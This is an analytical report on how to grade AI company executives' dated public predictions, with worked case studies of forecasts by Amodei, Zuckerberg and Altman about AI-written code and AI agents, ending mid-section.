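# How AI company leaders' short-range predictions have turned out since 2019

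## What counts as a checkable prediction and how to grade it

Leaders of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems often publicly predict what those systems will do within months or a few years. They have given dates for AI that writes most of a company's software, AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input), automated research, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's term for AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Many of those dates have now passed, so the predictions can be compared with what happened.

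Governments and investors plan around AI company leaders' predictions. These leaders see models months before the public does and know how much computing power their companies have ordered, but they also raise money and recruit staff on the promise of fast progress. Builders of self-driving cars and fusion reactors had a similar mix of inside knowledge and self-interest, and they repeatedly missed their predicted dates. Whether AI leaders appear to have been more accurate depends a good deal on small decisions about what counts as a prediction and what counts as its coming true, so it is best to make those decisions before looking at any results.

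### Whose claims count

A checkable prediction is a public statement with a deadline and an outcome that a third party could look up. This report covers predictions that frontier AI executives made while in their posts. These executives are the chief executives, founders and other senior leaders of companies that train the most capable AI models. Six people made most of the predictions.

- Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021 and has been its chief executive since. Amodei was earlier vice president of research at OpenAI, according to the World Economic Forum's *Dario Amodei* page. All seven Anthropic co-founders left OpenAI in 2020, Palazzolo reports.
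- Sam Altman has led OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, since 2019, apart from a few days in November 2023 after its board removed him. Altman was still chief executive on 1 December 2026, when Moore (2026), in *The rate of change has really been astonishing*, covered his remarks on the pace of AI.
- Elon Musk founded xAI, the maker of the Grok models, on 9 March 2023. SpaceX bought it on 2 February 2026, by the dates in Quartz, and Musk is chief executive and board chair of SpaceX, as Fortune (2026) noted from its share prospectus.
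- Mark Zuckerberg has run Meta, which began as Facebook, since 2004. Meta trains the Llama models.
- Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the model developer Inflection AI in 2022 and moved in March 2024 to a new post as chief executive of Microsoft AI, which Microsoft (2024) announced. In 2026 Microsoft narrowed the job to frontier models and "superintelligence", GeekWire reported.
- Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and led it, from 2014 as part of Google, until August 2026. Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, then told staff that Hassabis would hand over the daily running and become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Those are senior posts too, so his later statements still count.

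The same rule covers a few other senior leaders of these companies and official statements by OpenAI and Anthropic, even unsigned ones. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts, quotes one statement from each company. Anthropic expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, and OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026.

The requirement that a speaker hold a leadership post at an AI company when making a prediction matters most for Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 but left its board in 2018. For the next five years, he talked about AI as the head of Tesla and SpaceX. His remarks from that period can serve as background but don't count toward the totals, and his promises about self-driving Teslas belong with the self-driving industry's predictions.

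This report excludes three groups of frequent predictors. Investors such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and sellers of business software such as Bindu Reddy of Abacus.AI do not run the training of the most capable models, so their records can't be used to test whether inside knowledge helps. Staff researchers do have inside knowledge, and excluding them means losing some useful predictions. For example, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would work on their own for full eight-hour days by mid-2026, which is easier to check than most chief executives' predictions. The report still excludes researchers because thousands of them post predictions, and anyone choosing among those afterwards could build almost any record they liked.

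Selection can bias the results even when the list of speakers is fixed. Taylor found that predictions about 2025 had mostly overestimated AI, and pointed out that people who expect the most from AI are more likely to make notable near-term predictions. Memory probably adds to the bias, because journalists quote failed deadlines for years but forget forecasts that quietly came true. A list of famous predictions will therefore tend to look less accurate than the same people's full record.

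### Four kinds of statement

Public scorecards tend to mix strong claims with weak ones. Taylor's collection lists forecasts, hedges and company expectations under the same yearly headings. Graders need to separate them, because a failure means something different in each case.

A forecast is a statement of what the speaker believes will happen. In 2025, for example, Suleyman said of AI that can act over very long stretches of time, "we basically have that by the end of next year". A statement softened by "probably", "I expect" or "I would guess" is still a forecast, because the speaker is less confident but still believes the event is more likely than not. The main tally consists of forecasts, each graded against the outcome.

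A company goal describes what the speaker intends to bring about. For example, OpenAI aimed to build an AI "research intern", and *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman announced in September 2026 that the company had done so. We grade dated goals like any other forecast but count them separately. Managers often set targets they only half expect to meet, because a hard target gets more out of a team, so a missed goal is weak evidence of bad foresight. A goal the company reports as met raises a different concern, because the company usually both defined the goal and judged the result.

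A speaker who hedges claims only that something could happen. "We may see AI do this next year" is consistent with AI either doing it or not, so it can't be graded unless the speaker attaches a probability. Hedges and forecasts often appear together. Musk said in 2025 that digital superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human at anything, "may happen this year" and, failing that, would come "next year for sure". The first half is a hedge, and the second is a forecast with a deadline of 31 December 2026. Either half can be quoted accurately on its own, so a critic can quote only the forecast and a defender only the hedge.

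Launch promises are the easiest to check because a release has a public date. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its original June target. This report counts a product as launched on the first day ordinary customers could use it, not when it was demonstrated on stage or previewed for chosen partners. This report also tallies launch promises separately, because they test a company's control over its schedule more than its knowledge of where AI is going. A company can keep such a promise by putting the promised name on a weaker model.

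### The record for each claim

Most arguments about whether a prediction came true are about what was predicted. Writing down seven things before looking at the outcome settles many of these arguments in advance. The right-hand column gives an example of each, using an invented claim by a fictional chief executive.

| Field | What to write down | Invented claim |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | The sentence as spoken, with its neighbours | "In six months AI will write half the code." |
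| Date | The day of the statement, not of a later article about it | 1 January 2024 |
| Deadline | The last day that the wording allows | 1 July 2024 |
| Threshold | The amount or event that would make it true | Half |
| Population | Whose code, which workers, which tasks | Not stated |
| Hedge | Any "may", "probably" or stated probability | None |
| Source of the outcome | Who measured the result, how and when | The company's own count; a survey of the industry |

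Vague deadlines need a convention. Choosing the latest date gives the speaker the benefit of the doubt, so "three to six months" ends at six months, "next year" on 31 December and "mid-2026" on 30 June. "Soon" has no deadline. The record should quote each prediction exactly, because a paraphrase can easily turn "may" into "will". The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field that ends with predictions for the coming year, never edits a prediction after publication, and the same rule should apply when recording other people's predictions.

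The outcome needs as much care as the claim. Often only the company whose leader made the prediction can measure it. An outside measurement is best where one exists. Otherwise, a figure in a formal document deserves more trust than a remark in an interview. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an analysis by the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes this distinction. It accepts precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models, because they go through more checks, and it gives much less weight to Amodei's offhand statements. It points out that Amodei has an incentive to suggest both that his prediction came true and that AI is moving fast.

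Speakers leave the population field empty more often than any other, and that field alone can decide whether a prediction is a hit or a miss. Suppose that on 1 July 2024 AI writes 60 percent of the code at the invented executive's company and 20 percent of the code in the world. The prediction "In six months AI will write half of our code" would then be a hit, while "In six months AI will write half of all code" would be a miss. The executive's actual words, "half the code", could mean either. Amodei's March 2025 forecast that AI would soon write 90 percent of code has the same gap, which is one reason people still disagree about it.

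The word "code" is also ambiguous. It can mean merged code, which a company has accepted into its shared codebase, or all code written, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away. Models write much more code than companies merge, so their share of merged code can differ widely from their share of all code.

When a prediction doesn't specify the population it covers, it is fair to grade both the narrow and wide readings, and to count in the totals whichever one the surrounding sentences better support. Redwood Research charitably judged Amodei's forecast as one about Anthropic alone, but said that a reading about all professional software engineering would also be reasonable and would make the forecast look substantially worse.

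### Five verdicts

The cut-off is 5 December 2026. On that day every claim has one of five verdicts:

- Hit: the event happened by the deadline and met every stated condition.
- Partial: by the deadline the event had happened in substance, but a stated condition failed.
- Miss: the deadline passed without the event.
- Open: the deadline is still ahead and the event has not happened.
- Ungradable: the wording is too loose for any outcome to settle it.

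Partial grades leave the most room for favouritism. The State of AI Report gives a partial when an event came but was bigger or smaller than predicted, when a company other than the one named carried the trend, or when a figure came close to the stated threshold without reaching it. This definition is workable if each partial is listed with the condition that failed. The report's team grades its own predictions and advises readers to be suspicious of the partials. That advice is sound, because half credit for partials can change a record a great deal. It raises the report's 2025 score from 20 percent (two hits out of ten) to 45 percent. Any total should therefore appear both with hits alone and with half credit for partials.

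A prediction that comes true after its deadline is graded a miss, not a partial. The State of AI Report predicted in 2018 that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked the prediction a miss in 2019, although by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The deadline was part of the forecast, so a miss is the right grade, though it may seem harsh when the direction was right. Someone who had moved a factory in 2018 because of the forecast would have waited three years past the deadline for it to come true.

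A prediction for 2028 can be graded a hit in 2026, but it cannot be graded a miss until 2028 is over. Early hits should therefore be reported separately, because the share of hits will be too high if they are counted with predictions whose deadlines have passed.

When someone repeats a prediction with a later date each time the old date passes, the prediction has a rolling deadline. Each dated version is a separate claim with its own verdict, so a new date does not cancel an old one. Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", and in 2025 he moved to "next year for sure" in the superintelligence forecast.

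The ungradable verdict gives vague speakers an advantage, because an executive who speaks of "remarkable new capabilities in the coming years" cannot be marked wrong the way one who names a number and a month can. Redwood Research worried that its own criticism of Amodei would add to the incentive to avoid specifics, and argued that company leaders deserve praise for short-term predictions that others can judge. Reporting each speaker's count of ungradable statements next to the hits and misses partly corrects for this by showing how often the speaker was vague.

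### The slip ratio

A miss by a week and a miss by ten years get the same verdict, so the verdicts cannot show whether AI leaders slip the way builders of fusion reactors do. For that it helps to measure lateness against the time the speaker originally asked for:

slip ratio = (time from the statement to the event) ÷ (time from the statement to the deadline)

A ratio of 1 or less means the event happened on time. In its wide form, the invented claim is that AI will write half of all code within six months. If AI reached that share after fifteen months, in April 2025, the ratio would be 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5, meaning the event took two and a half times as long as the executive said it would.

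If the event has still not happened, we can calculate only a minimum for the ratio. If AI still wrote less than half of all code on 5 December 2026, just over 35 months after the statement, the ratio would be at least 35 ÷ 6, or about 5.8, and it would rise with every further month. A prediction whose deadline passed last month has a minimum barely above 1, however far off the event may be. Averaging these minimums as if they were final values would therefore understate how late the predicted events are. The median, the middle value of the list, is safer because a minimum that is already above it cannot change it, whatever the final ratio turns out to be.

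The same delay raises the ratio of actual to predicted time more when the deadline is short. A delay of nine months gives a ratio of 2.5 on a six-month prediction but only 1.08 on a ten-year one. This is mostly the right way to grade for people deciding whether to believe the next forecast, because they need to know how far to stretch the stated period. The nine months matter more to people planning for the event itself, so the grade should include the delay in months as well as the ratio.

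### Scores for probabilities

Verdicts and slip ratios don't reflect how confident the speaker was. A speaker who says "90 percent likely" and one who says "slightly more likely than not" both get a miss if the event doesn't happen, although the first was more wrong. Forecasting researchers have two standard ways to account for confidence.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the invented executive had put the chance at 80 percent, the score would be (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happened and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25 each time. Squaring the gap makes it best for people to announce the probability they believe. If a person believes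 the chance is q but announces p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). They can change only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q.

The logarithmic score also rewards honesty but penalizes overconfidence far more heavily. It is the logarithm of the probability the speaker gave to what happened, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A prediction made at 80 percent scores log₂ 0.8, or about −0.32 bits, if it comes true and log₂ 0.2, or about −2.32 bits, if it doesn't. A perfect score is zero. A speaker who gives 100 percent and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1 but a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no later success can make up for.

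Outsiders sometimes state the probability that these formulas require. Taylor's collection includes a prediction by Aidan McLau, at a probability of 0.6, that one of OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models would in 2025 solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. None did, so the prediction gets a Brier score of 0.36 and a logarithmic score of about −1.32 bits. Executives seldom give a probability. They say "will", "quite likely" or "for sure", and whoever grades the prediction has to decide what probability those words meant.

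Redwood Research, for example, converted Amodei's prediction of three to six months into a probability. It assumed a median of about four and a half months and from that inferred a roughly 65 percent chance that the event would happen within six. At 65 percent, a miss has a Brier score of 0.42 and a logarithmic score of about −1.5 bits. Redwood Research guessed that its own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, which implies that it would have put the chance of failure at somewhat more than 70 percent. The method is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on the assumed 65 percent. At 90 percent, which is also a fair reading of a confident "we'll be there", the same miss scores 0.81 and about −3.3 bits.

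If a grader reads "for sure" as 100 percent, a single miss incurs an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score, so the assumed probability has to be below 100 percent. A report should print the assumed probability next to any score that depends on it, along with the result for at least one other plausible value. If an executive beats an outside forecaster at an assumed probability of 65 percent but loses at 80 percent, the comparison has not settled which of them was the better forecaster.

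## How much code AI writes

Amodei made the forecast about code on 10 March 2025, in a public conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute. The forecast is a good first test of the grading procedure because it has a number and a deadline, the deadline passed more than a year ago, and people who agree on most of the facts still disagree about whether he was right.

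### What Amodei said

In the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), the interviewer, Mike Froman, asked what AI would do to jobs. Amodei cited programming as a field where AI was making the most progress. He described a world in which AI was "writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it.

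Amodei then said that programmers would still have to specify what the program was for, make the main design decisions, fit the new code to code that other people had written, and notice when a design was insecure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as they did those parts. He also expected AI to take over these "little islands" eventually, but gave no date. The forecast was about who writes the code, so it isn't wrong just because companies still employ programmers.

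"I think we'll be there" is a forecast, and its latest deadline is 10 September 2025. The twelve-month sentence is hedged with "may", so it is classed as ungradable. Amodei gave a probability of "70 or 80 percent" that evening, but it was for a much bigger claim, that models would match Nobel laureates across many fields within two to four years, so it shouldn't be applied to the sentence about code.

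Amodei had said "the code" without ever specifying whose, but journalists changed the claim almost at once. Three days later, Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reported that AI would be writing 90 percent of "all the code produced". A photo caption in the same article stated that AI would write all code within a year, omitting Amodei's "may". The Information also wrote "all code" when the six months ended.

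### The figures since then

Nobody measures how much of the world's code AI writes, but there is a fair amount of evidence about Anthropic's. The most careful measurement is in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on how the company uses its models to develop new ones. The latest figure comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) describes the prospectus in detail. Anthropic repeated the figure a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes the passage.

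Most of the evidence for the months in between comes from remarks by Amodei and by Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) gives both Cherny's number and a lower one from a company spokesperson. The only outside estimate is by Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research analysis and drew on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic staff.

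| Date | AI's share | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code | Measurement, Anthropic |
| September 2025 | "70, 80, 90%" | Code written at Anthropic | Amodei, speaking, quoted by Redwood Research |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Merged code | Greenblatt's estimate, Redwood Research |
| October 2025 | 90%, then "on many teams" | Code written at Anthropic | Amodei, speaking, quoted by Redwood Research |
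| January 2026 | "Pretty much 100%" | Code across the company | Cherny, in a post on X, quoted by Nolan |
| January 2026 | 70–90% | Code across the company | Spokesperson, in Nolan |
| May 2026 | More than 80% | Lines merged to production | Measurement, Anthropic |
| June 2026 | 90% or more | All code, with scripts and experiments | Leaders' estimates, in Anthropic |
| September 2026 | More than 90% | "Code contributions", not defined | Prospectus, in Montoro |

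People at Anthropic have tended to give higher figures when speaking than the company or Greenblatt reached through more careful counts or estimates. In October 2025, Amodei said 90 percent, far above Greenblatt's 50 percent. An Anthropic employee also said 90 percent at a conference, and Greenblatt later concluded this was simply false. In January 2026, Cherny said "pretty much 100%", which was above the top of the spokesperson's range.

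Part of the gap comes from counting different things. According to a footnote in Anthropic's June report, the leaders' 90 percent includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80 percent covers only merged lines that the company can trace to Claude. The 80 percent is probably too low, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes files that other software generated. News coverage of the report blurred the difference. The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and The Decoder's was *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

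It is harder to tell whether the September figure measures the same thing as the May one. Montoro points out that the prospectus doesn't define "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. But the passage Europa Press quotes goes on to discuss code contributed to the company's codebase, which sounds like merged code. Anthropic used "code contributed" in that sense in a June chart.

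The volume figures are a reason for doubt, however. In June Anthropic reported that the typical engineer had merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the prospectus, the average for the third quarter is more than 45 times the 2024 level. Output may have grown more than fivefold in one quarter, or the company may have changed what it counts. An average can also be far above the typical value if a few engineers run large teams of agents. The September figure most likely refers to merged code, but I wouldn't treat the increase from 80 to 90 percent as a precise measurement.

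### Three readings, three verdicts

If the forecast meant all software, it was clearly wrong. Just after the deadline, ITPro found in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* that the forecast was nowhere near fulfilled. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in late 2024 that AI wrote more than 25 percent of the company's code. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code in its repositories was written by software.

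Those two figures aren't quite comparable. Fore reports Google's as a share of new code, whereas Nadella's, taken literally, covers all the code Microsoft has stored, including code written long before AI could program. Both shares had probably grown by September 2025, but they would have had to triple to reach 90 percent. A study in *Science*, which Nolan cites, estimated that AI wrote about 29 percent of American Python functions on GitHub, the site that hosts most of the world's software projects. Journal articles take months to appear, so that estimate covers code from before 2026.

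It is unclear whether AI has since passed 90 percent of the world's code. GitHub recorded about one billion commits (saved batches of changes) in 2025 and by mid-2026 was on course for 14 billion a year, according to Anthropic. If people working without AI still make a billion commits a year, AI accounts for 13 of every 14, or about 93 percent. But The Next Web put Claude Code's share of public commits at 4.5 percent. That is a minimum for AI as a whole, because there are many other tools and programmers often paste in AI's code under their own names. With figures this far apart, the wide reading has no slip ratio. If the share was still below 90 percent on 5 December 2026, the ratio would be at least 3.5.

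**Anthropic's merged code.** Amodei's prediction also missed on this measure, but the delay is easier to estimate. A month after the deadline, Greenblatt put the share at about half. If the September 2026 figure covers merged code, Claude reached 90 percent no later than about 18 months after the statement, for a slip ratio of at most 18 ÷ 6 = 3. Anthropic's measurement for May 2026, about 14 months after the statement, was "more than 80 percent". If the true share was still under 90 percent then, the ratio is at least 2.3. Under both assumptions, the prediction came true between eight months and a year late.

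Greenblatt thought AI's share of Anthropic's code in October 2025 would be closer to 90 percent than to 50 if all useful code were counted, including scripts that are run only once. Amodei's own range a month earlier started at 70 percent. These estimates are close enough to rate the prediction partly correct, though it missed the 90 percent threshold. The evidence is thin because nobody seems to have counted the scripts.

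Amodei's forecast is better read as covering all software, so it counts as a miss in the totals. Froman had asked about employment in general, and Amodei went on to say that AI would eventually do everything people can "in every industry". Only the words "what we are finding", just before the number, hint that he had Anthropic's own experience in mind. The all-software reading has no slip ratio, so this report uses the merged-code range of 2.3 to 3 instead.

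Amodei's critics weren't necessarily better forecasters. The day after Amodei spoke, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, disagreed and said AI would write "more like 20-30%" of code, as Fore reported. Google had already reported a similar share, and Microsoft did the next month. Krishna gave no deadline, so his prediction can't be graded, but as a guess about where that share would level off, it was badly wrong for Anthropic within months.

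### What one bit means

Amodei's prediction had not come true by September 2025. Greenblatt's estimated lead of a little over one bit means that he would have given that outcome about twice the probability that Amodei's words implied, since one bit is a factor of two.

Suppose Amodei and a sceptic each split $100 between "yes" and "no" according to their beliefs, and the $200 is then divided in proportion to how much each put on the right answer. Greenblatt inferred that Amodei gave "yes" a 65 percent chance, so Amodei puts $65 on yes and $35 on no. The sceptic puts $30 on yes and $70 on no. When the answer turns out to be no, Amodei gets back about $67 and the sceptic about $133.

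A reader who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now trust the sceptic about twice as much, at least on questions of this kind. That is a modest shift, and judging any forecaster well takes several such results. Three independent misses of the same size would make the ratio eight to one. Greenblatt, the sceptic, also had an advantage over Amodei because he worked out his probability only after the forecast had failed, though he had predicted that it would.

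In October 2025, Greenblatt also predicted that a reasonable version of Amodei's claim would come true between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it. Judged by merged code, that prediction was probably either barely right or slightly too early. It was much closer than Amodei's, though Greenblatt had seven more months of evidence.

### Amodei's defence

In September 2025 Amodei complained that people had misread the forecast and thought it had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* quotes a fuller version of the argument. Amodei said that when Claude writes 90 percent of the code, a company usually needs "just as many software engineers" to edit, write the hardest tenth or supervise the models. This is a fair answer to anyone who took the claim as a forecast of mass layoffs,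 and it fits what he told Froman in March about the work left for programmers.

Amodei's defense of the number itself was weaker. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90 percent of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Articles soon reported that AI was writing 90 percent of Anthropic's code.

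Greenblatt thought Amodei had taken back the claim without clearly correcting it, and that the journalists who ran with the first half of the answer had behaved quite reasonably. He objected less to bold predictions, including this one, than to a failure to admit when they were wrong. He also noted in Amodei's defense that people often leave out the "may" in the twelve-month prediction. I think Greenblatt is right about the retraction, because Amodei narrowed his claim from "the code" to "many teams" only after Benioff pressed him.

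In a later interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that AI had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", though he wasn't sure he would have predicted "the specific direction of code". An error of a year or two is enough to make a six-month forecast wrong, though it hardly matters in a ten-year one.

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, had put the twelve-month claim in his calendar, expecting to laugh at it. When the day came, he wrote in *Claim Chowder* (2026) that Amodei was wrong only in being "too facile". Gruber guessed that AI was by then generating at least 90 percent of new lines. He thought Amodei had missed that people were also using AI to make apps, services and libraries that nobody would otherwise have written. Gruber offered no measurement, and he was writing six months after the 90 percent deadline, so his view doesn't change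 the verdict. But he was right about the extra software, which is a large part of why the share of code is hard to forecast.

### Why the share says little about productivity

AI's share of code can rise steeply while people get little more done. If a programmer who writes 100 lines a day by hand starts having AI write another 900 for small tools that nobody much needs, AI's share goes from zero to 90 percent, but the programmer's useful output barely changes.

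Anthropic's figures suggest that a lot of Claude's code is additional in this way. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, when nearly all of it was written without Claude. Claude's share was just over 80 percent, or about six and a half times the 2024 daily amount. The rest was about one and a half times that amount, so the code written without Claude didn't shrink, even though Anthropic describes engineers as mostly directing and reviewing. Some of that code must be the machine-generated files mentioned in the footnote.

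Even when AI replaces lines that people would have typed, typing is only part of the job. Suppose writing code takes up 40 percent of an engineer's week and AI does nine tenths of it instantly. The same work now takes 64 percent of the week, so the engineer is about 1.6 times as fast overall, even though writing code is ten times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

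Greenblatt guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90 percent of their code. He thought the gain would be especially small if the share was high partly because staff were using the tools as much as possible to test them and learn to use them well. One reader of his analysis thought this estimate was too low and would have been surprised by a gain of less than four times, because engineers are supposed to check the code they merge.

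Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in its lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement" of its productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, taken during roughly the same period, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would with no AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower, since developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Later, when Claude's share of code was approaching or past 90 percent, the company estimated that Claude did only 26 percent of the work of developing new models, according to ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026).

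Additional code can still be useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, which is presumably why nobody had done it. A count of lines doesn't distinguish those fixes from changes to a tool that no one uses. However, in 2025 the cloud company Fastly found that developers spent about as long repairing AI's code as they had saved by using it, according to ITPro.

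Greenblatt would rather executives predict which engineering tasks AI can do alone, or how much it speeds up engineers. These are closer to what employers and governments want to know, but they are harder to grade, as Zuckerberg's predictions show.

### Zuckerberg's AI engineer

On a January 2025 investor call, Zuckerberg said that 2025 would be the year when an AI agent had the "coding and problem-solving abilities of around a good mid-level engineer". Fore adds that Zuckerberg hoped Meta would build it, but an agent from any company counts. The deadline was 31 December 2025.

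There is no standard measure of "a good mid-level engineer", but Anthropic's account of how its own staff progress provides a usable one. Beginners get precise instructions, such as to repair a broken export button. More experienced engineers get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and have to work out the method. Senior engineers decide which problems are worth the effort. By this measure, a mid-level AI engineer should be able to take a goal and work out how to reach it.

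At the end of 2025, agents could write a great deal of professional code but were weaker at solving problems. In January 2026, Anthropic's spokesperson said that AI wrote 70 to 90 percent of the company's code. On the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave Claude, it succeeded without correction about 26 percent of the time in November 2025 and 76 percent in May 2026. Another Claude model judged the results, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the increase. Many of the staff also thought in late 2025 that Claude's code was still worse than a person's. Nolan reported that in January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was still finding "subtle conceptual errors", needless complexity and leftover dead code in models' work.

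Models did approach full marks on SWE-bench, a test made of real bug reports. But a bug report already describes the problem, so a high score is better evidence for the coding half of the claim than for the rest.

The forecast is rated "partial" because it failed the problem-solving condition. By May 2026, Anthropic's staff rated Claude's code about equal to their own, and Claude's success rate on open-ended tasks had roughly tripled. If that counts as mid-level, the forecast came true in about 16 months instead of the 11 it allowed, a slip ratio of about 1.5. Someone with a higher standard for mid-level engineers could fairly call it a miss.

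Zuckerberg's other forecast was narrower. In April 2025 he guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for the Meta projects connected with developing Llama. The latest deadline was the end of October 2026, and the threshold, more than half, is clear. But Zuckerberg didn't list the projects, so even a company-wide figure from Meta wouldn't show whether he was right.

Other companies' figures can show only whether the forecast was plausible. Google's figure of a quarter predates the forecast, and Nadella gave Microsoft's 20 to 30 percent on stage with Zuckerberg the same month, so neither helps with a deadline in late 2026. Anthropic had reached about half of its merged code by October 2025 and more than 80 percent by May 2026. Even if Meta's AI developers were a year behind Anthropic, they would have passed half in time. The forecast probably came true, but it has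 to be rated ungradable because no one outside Meta can tell which code to count.

### Claims still open

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei extended his predictions from lines of code to the whole job of a software engineer. According to Nolan's summary, he said AI might be only six to twelve months from doing most or all of that job from start to finish. That claim is open until January 2027. It is softer than the 90 percent forecast, and a grader who reads "might" literally won't be able to grade it, whatever happens.

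Whether Amodei's claim proves right in January will depend largely on what "most" means. By mid-2026 Claude could take a loosely described problem and find a method, but Anthropic still saw large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue, and human review was delaying the work. A separate Anthropic study of Claude Code use found that success depended on how well users understood the problem, not on whether they had trained as programmers. Amodei has a reasonable chance of being right at the leading AI companies if "most" refers to the hours that engineers used to spend, but the claim looks likely to fail if the work includes deciding what to build and answering for the result.

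In its June 2026 report, Anthropic also predicted that Claude's code would be "strictly better" than its engineers' code "within the year", which on a generous reading means by June 2027. Anthropic's own staff will presumably be the judges, and they disagreed about the quality of Claude's code when the company made the prediction. In January 2026, Cherny predicted that most of the industry would see shares of AI-written code like Anthropic's "in the coming months", but this forecast can't be graded because it has no deadline.

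## AI agents at work

An AI agent is meant to take over a whole assignment, which may involve more than writing code. On 6 January 2025, Altman wrote in his blog post *Reflections* that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year, and that they might make a material difference to what companies produce.

The statement raises three questions: whether, by 31 December 2025, companies could buy agents, whether people used them regularly at work, and whether companies' output had changed measurably.

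### Whether a "may" can be wrong

Altman's sentence cannot be graded because he used "may" without giving a probability, so no outcome could prove him wrong. Marking such sentences as misses would punish speakers for admitting doubt.

One counterargument is that hardly anyone noticed the doubt in Altman's prediction. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) opened by reporting that agents "will" join the workforce, and VentureBeat (2025) also used "will" in a heading, though both quoted his original sentence further down. A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport called it a "bold prediction" in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*. Altman had also begun with "We believe", and he was describing products his own company was about to sell.

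That is a fair complaint about the sentence's effect, but the journalists, not Altman, changed the verb. Guessing what probability he meant by "may" doesn't help much either, because the score depends on the guess. If the prediction failed, it would get a Brier score of 0.09 if "may" meant 30 percent and 0.49 if it meant 70 percent. The claim therefore goes into the totals as ungradable. It is still worth working out how it would have done as a forecast, since so many people acted as if it were one.

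Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, soon went further. In an interview that Newport quotes, he said 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from being very smart to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. His statement is best treated as a promise to launch a product for such tasks, which OpenAI did.

### Agents on sale

Agents were already on sale when Altman published his blog post. The start-up Cognition had opened Devin, a programming agent, to paying customers in December 2024. OpenAI released its agent Operator 17 days after the post, so Altman almost certainly knew it was coming.

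| Agent | Maker | Main use | Available from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | OpenAI | Tasks in a web browser | 23 January 2025, on the $200-a-month plan in the US |
| Deep research | OpenAI | Searching the web and writing reports | 2 February 2025, on the same plan |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Programming | 22 May 2025, after a limited preview from 24 February |
| Codex | OpenAI | Programming | 16 May 2025, on the dearer plans |
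| Jules | Google | Programming | 20 May 2025, as a public test version |
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | Browsing, forms, documents | 17 July 2025 |

The first test was easy to pass, so passing it is little evidence of foresight. It also doesn't require agents to work well. When Operator launched, it completed only 38 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer use.

### Use and speed among programmers

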